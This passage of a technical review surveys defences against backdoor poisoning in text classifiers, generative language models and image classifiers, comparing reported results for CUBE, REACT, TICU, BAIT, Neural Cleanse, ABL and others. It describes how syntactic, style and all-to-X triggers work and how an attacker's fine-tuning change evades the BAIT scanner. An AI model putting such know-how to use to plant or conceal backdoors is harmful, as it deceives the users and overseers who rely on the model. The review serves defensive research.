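| Attack success, rare words | 100 | 40.30 | 49.94 | 58.27 |
| Attack success, fixed sentence | 100 | 81.31 | 53.79 | 66.37 |
| Attack success, syntax | 98.18 | 98.02 | 91.64 | 61.97 |
| Clean accuracy, syntactic backdoor | 90.93 | 89.84 | 80.64 | 79.28 |
| Clean accuracy, no backdoor | 92.20 | 91.32 | 85.11 | 82.02 |

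Back-translation changes words more than it changes clause order. Chinese normally puts a "when" or "if" clause before the main clause, so a sentence built on the attacker's template can easily keep its structure when translated into Chinese and back. Translating through a language that orders clauses differently might have worked better.

Rewriting into the common template works because it removes the opening clause and comma that the backdoored model responds to. It lowered the syntactic attack's success rate by 36 points, to 61.97%. Some of the remaining successes may not come from the backdoor. SCPN had by then rewritten each attacked sentence twice, and its paraphrases often lose the original sentiment. On a two-class task, a model that could not tell the sentiment might call about half the sentences positive. Qi and colleagues did not run the twice-rewritten sentences through a clean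 model, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor survived.

The same loss of meaning causes errors on ordinary users' text. Template rewriting lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy by 11.65 points and an unpoisoned model's by 10.18. A company that adopted it would misclassify about one more review in ten, even if no attack ever came. Qi and colleagues call both rewriting defences impractical for this reason. A modern language model would probably rewrite text better than SCPN and reduce the loss of accuracy.

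The choice of template also matters. S(NP)(VP)(.) worked as a trigger in *Hidden Killer*, and against an attack that uses it, the defence would put the trigger into every input.

Qi and colleagues suggest defending against style triggers by converting test inputs to another style before classifying them. They did not test this defence, and they warn about its effects on normal inputs. The new style would also need to differ from the attacker's.

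### Clustering the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples in it. CUBE, which Cui and colleagues published in 2022, does this without knowing the trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* describes its three stages:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, so that it learns an internal representation of each text.
2. Group texts whose representations lie close together.
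3. Remove the small, compact groups that are likely to contain the poisoned examples.

The defender then trains a new model on the remaining data.

CUBE can still cluster texts that share an abstract trigger because it compares their representations instead of their words. Two reviews in biblical style may have few words in common, but a model that uses the style to predict "positive" has to represent it, which tends to bring the reviews' representations closer together. The probe in *Hidden Killer* supports this, since it could distinguish SCPN's sentences from ordinary ones using only a backdoored BERT's representations. StyleBkd's extra loss might make its poisoned texts easier to cluster.

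Clustering works only if the poisoned texts are numerous and distinct enough to stand out. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on WebQA, a question-answering dataset, with a generative model and triggers that included inserted words and sentences. CUBE put many clean examples in the wrong group, and its silhouette scores were negative, meaning that texts tended to be closer to another group than to their own. Abstract triggers did not cause this failure, so clustering may be harder in generative tasks in general.

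### Adding counterexamples

REACT, the defence that You and colleagues published alongside LLMBkd, starts after someone has discovered an attack and collected examples of it. The defender writes new texts in the attacker's style that belong outside the target class, labels them correctly, adds them to the training set and retrains the model. If the attacker trained the model to classify reviews in a biblical style as positive, the defender adds negative reviews in that style, labelled negative. Style then predicts the label much less well, so the model has to rely on the content.

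You and colleagues compared REACT with CUBE and four other defences at a poisoning rate of 1%, using poisoned examples with correct labels. For every ten poisoned texts, REACT added eight counterexamples. That is about 55 new texts on SST-2 and 860 on AG's News. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Trigger | No defence | CUBE | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 86.1 | 91.4 | 22.1 |
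| SST-2 | Syntax | 51.8 | 64.9 | 36.6 |
| SST-2 | Biblical, GPT-3.5 | 96.7 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| SST-2 | No named style, GPT-3.5 | 39.7 | 33.8 | 21.7 |
| AG's News | Rare words | 77.2 | 51.6 | 13.8 |
| AG's News | Fixed sentence | 100 | 99.9 | 15.0 |
| AG's News | Syntax | 99.9 | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| AG's News | Biblical, GPT-3.5 | 99.9 | 17.6 | 37.7 |
| AG's News | No named style, GPT-3.5 | 96.1 | 45.2 | 32.7 |

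On AG's News, CUBE removed most of the effect of biblical style but none of the effect of a fixed sentence. Clustering can evidently detect abstract triggers, sometimes more easily than concrete ones. CUBE was much less reliable on the other datasets. On ToxiGen, biblical style still worked 99.0% of the time, the same as without a defence. The number of poisoned texts may explain the difference, because a 1% poisoning rate means more than 1,000 texts on AG's News but only about 60 to 70 on each of the others, too few to form an obvious cluster.

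The results for HSOL, the set of abusive tweets, appear to contain a copying error. For the syntactic trigger and STRAP's biblical style, the figures for all five older defences are identical to those for SST-2. If the HSOL figures are correct, even ONION halved the success of the syntactic attack on that dataset.

REACT lowered attack success in nearly every test, without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. You et al. write that it outperformed all the other defences, but on AG's News CUBE did better against biblical style and a style imitating Generation Z. REACT was less effective against the syntactic trigger than against the fixed sentence, and on ToxiGen the syntactic attack still succeeded 70.6% of the time. SCPN's distorted paraphrases probably account for part of this, because retraining cannot recover meaning that the paraphrased text has lost.

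REACT's main limitation is that it can't prevent the first attack. The defender also has to recognise that the collected examples share a style and be able to imitate it. This is easy with biblical English and harder with ChatGPT's ordinary style, although the defender could ask ChatGPT to write the counterexamples.

### Pruning attention heads

A user who downloads a trained model may never see the poisoned data. Chapagain and colleagues tried to repair backdoored models by removing attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which other words it draws on when it processes a word. They assumed that some heads support the backdoor and contribute little to performance on ordinary inputs.

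They compared six ways of choosing the heads. The gradient-based method first fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data, then scores head h in layer l by

I(h, l) = Σ ‖∂L/∂W‖₂, summed over batches of clean data,

where L is the classification loss and W is the head's key matrix, one of the sets of weights that it uses to compare words. A low score means that small changes to those weights would hardly affect the loss on clean data. The method removes the lowest-scoring heads a few at a time until validation accuracy falls below 85%, then restores the most important heads from the last step. It applies the same cuts to the original suspect model and fine-tunes that on clean data.

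Two other methods did best against style. One lets a reinforcement-learning agent choose the heads, and the other, called Bayesian pruning, removes the heads with the most stable output when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Chapagain and colleagues tested everything on BERT and SST-2, and measured the share of triggered negative sentences that the model called positive:

| Method | Syntax | Style |
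|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| PURE, an earlier pruning method | 34.53% | 29.53% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.37% | 29.52% |

Pruning added very little. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no pruning came within 1.7 points of the best method for syntactic triggers and within 0.2 points for style triggers, though its results varied by almost 4 points between runs. All the methods in the table kept clean accuracy between 91% and 93%.

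Even a perfect repair wouldn't bring these rates to zero, because clean models scored 12.5% and 25.5% with the syntactic trigger on SST-2. Gradient-based pruning may therefore have removed most of the backdoor effect that remained after fine-tuning. With the style trigger, the backdoored BERT scored 35% after ordinary fine-tuning, far below the 80% that Shen and colleagues reported for a clean BERT. The two groups trained on different amounts of data and may have used different styles, but the result is another reason to suspect that the 80% is too high.

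Chapagain and colleagues did not test inserted-word triggers, so their experiment can't show whether abstract triggers are harder to prune. Their introduction describes the defence as working without clean data, but all the methods involved fine-tuning on a private clean dataset.

### Unlearning with pairs of texts

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, by the same three researchers, compares syntactic triggers with inserted-text triggers. It first describes a flaw in gradient ascent, an older repair method that trains the model to do worse on the poisoned examples. This lowers the target class's score and raises the scores of the other classes, so the model may still recognise the trigger and assign the text to a different wrong class. The paper calls this trigger shifting.

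The new method, TICU, instead trains the model to ignore the trigger. It takes a clean text x, creates a triggered version T(x), and minimises

L = L_clean + λ₁ · [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ₂ · [1 − cos(h(x), h(T(x)))] + λ₃ · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

L_clean is the ordinary classification loss on clean texts. The predictions for x and T(x) are p and q, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much they differ. The next term compares the model's representations h of the two texts, and the last term keeps the weights θ near their starting values θ₀. The three λs were 1, 0.1 and 0.05.

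The table shows the results for BERT in per cent, including the accuracy of a model retrained from scratch on clean data:

| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on triggered texts after | Accuracy of retrained model on triggered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 100 | 9.54 | 92.04 | 91.20 |
| SST-2 | Fixed phrase | 100 | 11.51 | 90.44 | 89.40 |
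| SST-2 | Syntax | 94.85 | 32.57 | 73.92 | 74.83 |
| HSOL | Rare words | 100 | 5.47 | 95.21 | 95.00 |
| HSOL | Syntax | 99.68 | 47.55 | 74.65 | 74.77 |
| AG's News | Rare words | 99.87 | 9.33 | 90.40 | 89.63 |
| AG's News | Syntax | 98.27 | 20.00 | 80.60 | 78.26 |

The last two columns suggest that the success rates after repair overstate how much more persistent syntactic triggers are than inserted words. On HSOL, the repaired model classified 74.65% of the paraphrases correctly, and a model that had never seen poisoned data did no better. Most of the 47.55% attack success rate after repair therefore probably comes from the paraphraser, which may have removed the abuse from abusive tweets, rather than from a surviving backdoor.

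TICU left a backdoor in some larger models. On AG's News, Mistral (7 billion parameters) still assigned the target class to 69.07% of syntactic paraphrases from other classes. It classified 46.80% of all paraphrases correctly, compared with 78.50% for the retrained model.

The best older method lowered attack success more than TICU did in 14 of the 15 syntactic tests, but a method can also lower attack success through trigger shifting. On SST-2 with Llama 2, an older method lowered the syntactic attack's success to 5.96%, compared with 19.96% for TICU. But the older method's accuracy on triggered texts was only 66.89%, which means it labelled about 60% of the positive paraphrases negative. TICU came closer to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered texts in 9 of the 15 syntactic tests and 21 of the 30 tests with inserted text.

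In experiments that removed one term at a time, removing the last term raised attack success for the syntactic trigger on BERT from 47.55% to 89.54% on HSOL. This is puzzling because that term pulls the weights back towards the backdoored model, so one would expect it to preserve the backdoor. According to the paper, the term stabilises training.

To create T(x), the defender must know the trigger at least roughly. The experiments used CUBE to find likely poisoned examples and then recovered the template from them, but did not measure CUBE's accuracy. If the poisoning rate were below the 10% used in these experiments, or if the poisoned examples had correct labels, CUBE might select the wrong examples, and TICU would then train the model to ignore the wrong feature. TICU has not been tested on style triggers, which would also require a rewriter that reproduces the attacker's style.

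### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT, a 2025 scanner for generative models, looks for the attacker's output, so it doesn't need a description of the trigger. According to Wei and colleagues, it searches for a sequence of tokens that the model produces with unusual consistency across ordinary prompts. A normal model's continuation depends heavily on the prompt, but a model trained to add a particular advertisement tends to complete it once given the opening words, even without the trigger.

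The attacker's choice of trigger should therefore matter little, and Wei and colleagues found that it didn't. In their ten repeated runs on each of the four models, they counted a detection when BAIT recovered the actual advertisement:

| Trigger | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|
| Rare word | 80.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 95.0% |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT | 97.5% |
| Bible | 82.5% |
| Shakespeare | 87.5% |
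| Legal | 92.5% |
| Structure | 92.5% |
| Poetry | 97.5% |
| Informal | 97.5% |

BAIT found 91.7% of the backdoors triggered by one of the six named styles, so it detected these at least as well as backdoors triggered by a rare word. The experiment did not include a syntactic template, but there is no obvious reason why one would be harder to detect.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can evade it much more often. Wei and colleagues made an easy change to the fine-tuning data that lowered detection across all nine triggers from 91.4% to 31.9% and hardly affected the attacks' success. The scanner can also mistake harmless memorised text for an attacker's output, as it did with a standard line of HTML code on a Llama 3.1 model without a backdoor. The results table covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how often such false alarms occur.

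BAIT also works only when the attacker's target output is a fixed text. It has no single sequence to recover when a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the answer differs each time, or when the model is a classifier, which generates no text.

### What each defence requires

| Defence | Clean data | Knowledge of the trigger | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | A few texts to set the threshold | None | Inputs |
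| Back-translation | None | None | Inputs |
| Common template | None | That it is syntactic, and not the common template itself | Inputs |
| CUBE | None | None | Training data, and the means to retrain |
| REACT | Correctly labelled texts in the attacker's style | Examples of the attack | Training data, and the means to retrain |
| Pruning | A labelled dataset | None | Weights |
| TICU | A labelled dataset | An estimate, which CUBE can supply from the training data | Weights, and some poisoned examples |
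| BAIT | Ordinary prompts | None | The model's token probabilities |

Someone who downloads a classifier and has no access to its original training data can't run CUBE, and can run TICU only if they have caught some triggered inputs. Otherwise, they can use pruning or plain fine-tuning, both of which need clean labelled data, or rewrite every input, which lowers accuracy considerably. A customer who uses a classifier through someone else's server can't change its weights and can only filter or rewrite the inputs.

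## Image defences against input-dependent triggers and distributed targets

Most defences for image classifiers look for a side effect of the backdoor, such as a shortcut to one class or a prediction that hardly ever changes. Input-dependent triggers and distributed targets hide these side effects in different ways. An input-aware trigger works only on its own image, so a defender can't find it on one image and confirm it on another. With distributed targets, the trigger can be the same white square on every image, but the class it produces depends on what the image shows.

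| Defence | What it assumes | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One small pattern sends any image to the target class | Weights and clean images |
| STRIP | The trigger still works after blending with another image | Class probabilities and clean images |
| SCALE-UP | Triggered predictions survive larger pixel values | Predictions |
| IBD-PSC | Triggered predictions survive larger internal parameters | Weights |
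| Fine-Pruning | The backdoor uses neurons that clean images leave idle | Weights and clean images |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) | The model learns the backdoor before its main task | Control of training |
| The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B) | The same as ABL | Control of training |

### Searching for one small pattern

Neural Cleanse is a form of trigger inversion. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

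Σ L(f(x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁, summed over clean images x.

The first term is low when the pattern makes the model classify the images as t, and the second is low when the pattern covers little of the picture. Turning every image into a "ship" takes a large pattern in a clean model, but the attacker's small patch is enough in a backdoored one. The defender compares pattern sizes across classes with an anomaly index, which is high when one class has an unusually small pattern, and treats an index above 2 as a backdoor. To repair the model, the defender fine-tunes it on clean images that have the recovered pattern added but keep their correct labels.

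The input-aware attack stayed below the anomaly index threshold on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Nguyen and Tran explain that this is because no small pattern activates their backdoor on every image. But giving each image a different pattern isn't enough. When they left out the cross-trigger examples, the index rose to 9.43 even though the patterns still differed.

Cheng and colleagues found much the same with LOTUS, which assigns different patches to different parts of a class. The index was 5.34 with plain poisoning, 2.16 when training included correctly labelled images with a wrong patch, and 1.16 with their full method. They also report that Neural Cleanse and two related detectors, Pixel and ABS, detected Salem and colleagues' dynamic attack, the hidden-string attack and LIRA, but missed WaNet, the input-aware attack and LOTUS. The three missed attacks all train the model to ignore triggers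 that resemble the real one but don't match it. This training seems to matter more for evading detection than how faint or varied the trigger is.

FeatRE, which searches the model's internal features as well as the image's pixels, detected WaNet and the input-aware attack but not LOTUS. That success may not be typical. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benchmark in which FeatRE detected only 44.0% of 1,350 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11.6% of clean ones. Neural Cleanse detected 47.2% and wrongly flagged 15.1%.

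Distributed targets defeat the search even when the trigger is a plain square. In the all-to-all map that Wang and colleagues published for CIFAR-10, the model labels cats with the square as "ship" and dogs with the square as "airplane". A defender searching for a pattern that makes the model label every image "ship" won't settle on the square, because it works on only one of the nine other classes. Wang and colleagues measured the recovered patterns and found one clearly smaller than the rest only when the attack had a single target. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that Neural Cleanse looks for triggers that work on arbitrary inputs, so a backdoor limited to some source classes is harder to detect.

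With two targets, the assumption can still nearly hold. The published two-target map sends seven of the nine other classes to "dog", so the square is almost a universal trigger for that class. This may be why Neural Cleanse sometimes succeeded against two targets.

### Predictions that survive interference

STRIP examines each image as it arrives. It blends the image with N clean images in turn, runs the blends through the model and calculates the average entropy of the predictions:

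H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ · log pₙᵢ,

where pₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. An ordinary image produces varied, uncertain predictions and so a high entropy. A fixed trigger usually remains visible in the blends and keeps producing the target class, so the entropy is low. The defender rejects images whose entropy falls below a threshold. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) calibrates such thresholds on clean images, aiming to reject 5% of them by mistake. It then reports the share of clean images blocked alongside the attack success that remains after rejection.

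Blending disrupts an input-aware trigger because the trigger no longer matches the altered picture. Nguyen and Tran found that the entropies for their triggered images covered a similar range to those of a clean model. They also used GradCam, which produces a heatmap of the regions that influence a prediction. The heatmaps highlighted the trigger for BadNets and two other older attacks, but spread across the image for their own attack. Nguyen and Tran suggest that the model has to compare the trigger with the picture, so both are important to the prediction.

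SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. IBD-PSC instead amplifies the parameters of a growing number of the model's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. Clean images tend to change class under this amplification, while images with a single-target trigger tend to keep theirs.

Wang and colleagues found that All-to-X backdoors lose this stability. Under amplification, accuracy on triggered images stayed stable with one target but dropped rapidly with more. They conclude that the model overfits less to the trigger as the number of targets grows. That may be true, but misrecognition alone could explain the drop. As with a blurred photograph, the predicted class changes once the model misrecognises the image, even if it still detects the trigger.

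STRIP should fail against distributed targets for the same reason, although Wang and colleagues didn't test it. Nguyen and Tran's all-to-all model evaded STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning. But their trigger also evades all three with a single target, so the result doesn't show what the extra targets contributed.

### Removing neurons and fine-tuning

A defender using Fine-Pruning runs clean images through the model and gradually removes the neurons that respond least. If those neurons serve only the backdoor, attack success should fall sharply while clean accuracy stays high. With the input-aware attack, clean accuracy was never substantially higher than attack success during pruning.

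Nguyen and Tran also tried Mode Connectivity, which uses a small clean dataset to train a curved path of intermediate models between two tampered ones. The defender hopes to find a model on the path that is still accurate but whose backdoor no longer works. On CIFAR-10, the error rates on clean and triggered images were always close. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, at the middle of the path with 2,500 clean images.

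Cheng and colleagues obtained very different results when they compared LOTUS with older attacks. They gave each defence 5% of CIFAR-10's training data and used a VGG11 model. NAD repairs a model by distilling its attention patterns, and ANP prunes neurons that are sensitive to small changes. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD | ANP |
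|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Input-aware | 99.65 | 2.78 | 0.17 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| WaNet | 98.57 | 1.37 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Hidden string | 99.96 | 2.72 | 14.27 | 2.83 | 10.01 |
| LIRA | 100 | 2.19 | 12.14 | 2.32 | 37.91 |
| LOTUS | 93.80 | 46.90 | 44.90 | 42.30 | 34.90 |

Fine-Pruning removed the input-aware backdoor almost completely and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. Plain fine-tuning worked nearly as well but lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. This conflicts with Nguyen and Tran's result, most likely because they describe only the pruning step, while the complete Fine-Pruning method also fine-tunes the model on clean data. The two groups also used different networks. A trigger that is hard to detect can therefore still be easy to remove if the defender has some clean data and is willing to retrain every suspect model.

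LOTUS was much harder to remove. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the link between the patches and the parts of the class, which is hard to unlearn. They designed LOTUS and had no particular reason to make the older attacks more durable, so independent tests of all the results in the table would be useful.

Distributed targets also make pruning harder. Wang and colleagues argue that the model has to recognise the original class before it can redirect a triggered image, so the backdoor shares most of its neurons with ordinary classification. Their version of Fine-Pruning used 10,000 clean images to prune 20% of the channels in one layer, and they mention no fine-tuning afterwards. These experiments don't test whether ordinary fine-tuning would remove an All-to-X backdoor as easily as it removed the input-aware one.

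### Catching the backdoor early in training

ABL works during training. It relies on a model usually learning "white square means airplane" faster than it learns to recognise airplanes. The defender trains for a few epochs (passes through the data), sets aside the examples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned, continues training, and then makes the model unlearn those examples by raising their loss. V&B starts from a similar observation. It lets the poisoned data backdoor one network, uses that network to sort the examples, and trains a second, clean network on those that look safe.

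Neither method helps against the input-aware attack in its usual setting, because the attacker trains the model and delivers it finished. Both are relevant to attackers who only supply data, including Wang and colleagues' All-to-X attacker.

An All-to-X task is not easier to learn than the main task, because it depends on the main task. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, the loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly only with a single target. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean images, so selecting the images with the lowest loss would mostly pick clean ones.

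### Six defences against All-to-X

Wang and colleagues used a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a white square as the trigger, to test all the defences in the opening table except STRIP. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC only detect suspicious images, so the researchers used them to select 1% of the training data and then unlearned those images as ABL does.

With 5% of the data poisoned, the six defences lowered the single-target attack's success rate from 97.4% to less than 12.1%. With two, five, eight or ten targets and the usual cyclic or random maps, the success rate stayed above 70% in half the settings. Some defences still worked when there were few targets. For example, the attack's success rate after V&B was 4.6% with two targets, 58.9% with five and 85.4% with ten.

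They also tested their optimised maps at lower poisoning rates. The table gives attack success after each defence, in per cent, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs:

| Defence | 8 targets, 0.2% poisoned | 8 targets, 0.4% | 8 targets, 0.6% | 2 targets, 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47.8 ± 23.7 | 64.7 ± 16.2 | 81.0 ± 1.0 | 26.5 ± 27.3 |
| IBD-PSC | 46.6 ± 4.4 | 57.3 ± 8.5 | 66.0 ± 6.6 | 18.8 ± 31.8 |
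| SCALE-UP | 48.8 ± 8.1 | 70.2 ± 3.1 | 74.7 ± 1.6 | 85.1 ± 0.3 |
| ABL | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 19.0 ± 3.7 | 62.6 ± 6.4 | 77.1 ± 5.2 |
| V&B | 67.8 ± 6.2 | 84.4 ± 2.8 | 88.0 ± 4.2 | 37.5 ± 10.3 |
| Fine-Pruning | 47.4 ± 9.8 | 72.2 ± 2.2 | 64.9 ± 30.0 | 42.5 ± 34.6 |

ABL at a poisoning rate of 0.2% is an exception to the claim that existing defences fail. It left only 0.7% to 3.9% attack success for every number of targets above one that Wang and colleagues tested, with both the baseline and the optimised maps. They don't explain this result, which is hard to reconcile with their account of why ABL fails. The backdoor is weak at that rate, but weakness alone can't be the reason, because SCALE-UP used the same unlearning step on the same share of the data and left 48.8%. Perhaps ABL found the 100 poisoned images even though the model learned them slowly, or its training procedure kept the model from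 learning from so few examples.

The large standard deviations come mostly from Neural Cleanse, IBD-PSC and Fine-Pruning. A result such as 18.8 ± 31.8 probably means that the backdoor disappeared in most runs and survived almost intact in one, not that the defence usually leaves about 19%. Wang and colleagues confirm that some defences occasionally succeed when there are two targets.

The optimised maps had higher success rates than the baseline maps in 58 of 72 comparisons under defence, with average gains of 5.7 points for two targets and 13.5 for ten. This doesn't necessarily mean they evade defences better, since they also had higher success rates without a defence.

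Wang and colleagues reduced the learning rate of ABL's unlearning step because the published settings damaged the accuracy of unattacked models. This change may also have weakened ABL against strong backdoors. Their results tables report only attack success, not the repaired models' accuracy on clean images.

### One-to-N under IBD-PSC

Wang and colleagues argue that an attack gains this resistance only if one trigger has many effects, and that many targets alone aren't enough. To test this, they compared All-to-X with the one-to-N attack, in which each strength of a patch has its own target. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and applied IBD-PSC.

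One-to-N's success rate was below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets, while All-to-X's rose from 5.9% with two targets to 43.0% with five, 51.6% with eight and 72.5% with ten. This difference fits what IBD-PSC tests. At any one strength, one-to-N's patch produces the same class whatever the picture shows, so the attack behaves like several single-target attacks in one model.

The comparison gives success rates only after the defence, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. In Yin and colleagues' tests, One-to-N worked poorly even without a defence, so a success rate below 40% might be due as much to a weak attack as to IBD-PSC. The All-to-X results with five and eight targets also have standard deviations of about 35 points.

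### Searching for pairs of classes

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) does not assume a single target class and searches for source and target classes together. It handles attacks with any number of source classes, each paired with any target. For a given source and target class, the search resembles that of Neural Cleanse but uses only images from the source class. In the all-to-all example, a search from "cat" to "ship" can find the white square because the square works on every cat.

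A small pattern for one pair is weak evidence of a backdoor, since a slight change may also make a clean model classify a cat as a dog. UMD therefore selects a set of suspicious pairs and judges them jointly by the sizes of their recovered triggers. It improved detection accuracy over the best earlier detectors by 17% on CIFAR-10, 4% on GTSRB and 8% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

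The number of ordered class pairs grows quickly, from 90 for ten classes to 39,800 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Searching pair by pair also does not help against input-aware triggers, because no single pattern works on all the images of even one source class.

Other defences added support for many targets later. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) repairs a model by moving its internal representations in directions that depend on the target class. Its basic version can't recognise an all-to-all attack, so the paper offers two workarounds. One assumes the defender knows that the attack is all-to-all and that each class maps to the next, so it would fail against an optimised map. The other doesn't use a target class.

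*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) is about networks that pass signals as discrete pulses. Its detector examines only the most suspicious class, so it needs a new threshold for all-to-all attacks. Its repair method does not assume a particular number of targets, and it lowered the all-to-all attack's success rate from 63.86% to 16.04%. The attack was already unreliable, and doubling the poisoning rate reduced its success rate to 11.81%.

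*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) makes a similar change for graph networks, which classify points in a network of connections. Its defence, PRAETORIAN, recovers and unlearns triggers separately for each suspicious group of labels instead of looking for one shared target label. It reduced the success rates of two multi-target attacks, which planted several backdoors at once, from 90.4% to 0.0% and from 96.0% to 2.2%. The paper argues that the method also covers all-to-all maps, which is plausible if each target leaves a recognisable group.

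### Probing the last layers

HTell, a detector by Yu and colleagues, tests how a model classifies random features, without looking for a trigger. It splits the model into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into class probabilities. The defender feeds random feature values straight into the head and averages the probability of each class. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so random features land there unusually often. If one class's average probability exceeds a threshold, the defender treats the model as backdoored and that class as the target.

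HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The attacks included WaNet, LIRA, the input-aware attack and the hidden-string attack. In a separate test, HTell detected 43 of 44 LOTUS models and wrongly flagged two of 44 clean ones. These results are strong evidence that a trigger that depends on the image can still leave a simple trace in the model.

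HTell needs no images, but it needs a threshold for each network architecture, and Yu and colleagues set these using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. Someone using an architecture they didn't cover would have to train a similar collection first. HTell also relies on the target class standing out from the others. An all-to-all attack makes every class a target, so there may be no outlier. The 99.03% figure doesn't show whether HTell can detect these attacks, because Yu and colleagues left their 700 all-to-all models out of the main benchmark.

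### Removing parts of the picture

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, present TRIM, which cleans each image before classification and needs only the model's predictions. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with an existing segmentation model, and ignore regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture, since they probably contain the main object.
2. Replace one region at a time with plausible content, and run each altered image through the classifier.
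3. Mark every region whose replacement changes the prediction.
4. Replace all the marked regions in the original image and classify the result.

TRIM should work equally well for any target map, because it only checks whether the prediction changes. The results support this for small triggers. These are averages over three fixed triggers, in per cent:

| Dataset and attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
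|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one target | 99.05 | 4.71 | 91.99 | 86.53 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 88.07 | 4.56 | 91.08 | 84.86 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, one target | 94.21 | 5.76 | 82.04 | 78.06 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, all-to-all | 51.78 | 6.90 | 72.95 | 72.29 |

The input-aware attack was TRIM's hardest case. TRIM reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.12% to 16.34%, while the best of three competing defences left it at 21.6%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that image-specific patterns are harder to isolate as regions and rarely match the triggers TRIM has stored from earlier images.

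The triggers in the all-to-all tests were only three pixels wide, which suits TRIM because it replaces small regions. The experiments don't include WaNet, LIRA or the hidden string, all of which change the whole image. TRIM would probably struggle with these because it leaves the largest regions untouched. It can also be slow, since one high-quality replacement takes nearly six seconds, though a simpler method takes about 0.02 seconds.

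### How to test a defence without assuming one target

A low success rate after repair usually means that a single-target attack's trigger has stopped working, but with many targets it may only mean that the model has become worse at recognising images. A defence that halves clean accuracy would also roughly halve an all-to-all attack's success, even if the backdoor were intact. A test should therefore report both clean accuracy and the share of triggered images that are assigned their true class. The second measure also reveals trigger shifting, as it did with text classifiers.

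Evaluations also need to vary the number of targets, because V&B looks excellent with two targets and nearly useless with ten. ABL's results depend just as heavily on the poisoning rate. When a defence succeeds completely in some runs and fails completely in others, the share of runs in which the backdoor survived is more informative than an average. Detectors need comparable tests on clean models, because lowering the threshold to detect attacks with many targets could easily increase false alarms.

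Testing only the attacker's trigger can also be misleading. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that standard defences can reduce a known trigger's success rate to chance while other patterns still activate the backdoor. It finds these patterns by optimising a small change to each image so that the model's internal features move in the same direction as they do under the original trigger. After repairing an All-to-X model, a defender could run this search for each pair of source and target classes, and run it on a clean model for comparison.

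The hardest test for a defence would be a backdoor that combines an image-specific trigger with many targets. Nguyen and Tran built such a model in 2020, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested all-to-all maps only with fixed triggers, and Wang and colleagues used a white square in all their defence experiments. Fine-tuning would be a sensible first defence to try against the combination, because it nearly eliminated the single-target input-aware backdoor and doesn't require finding the trigger or the target.
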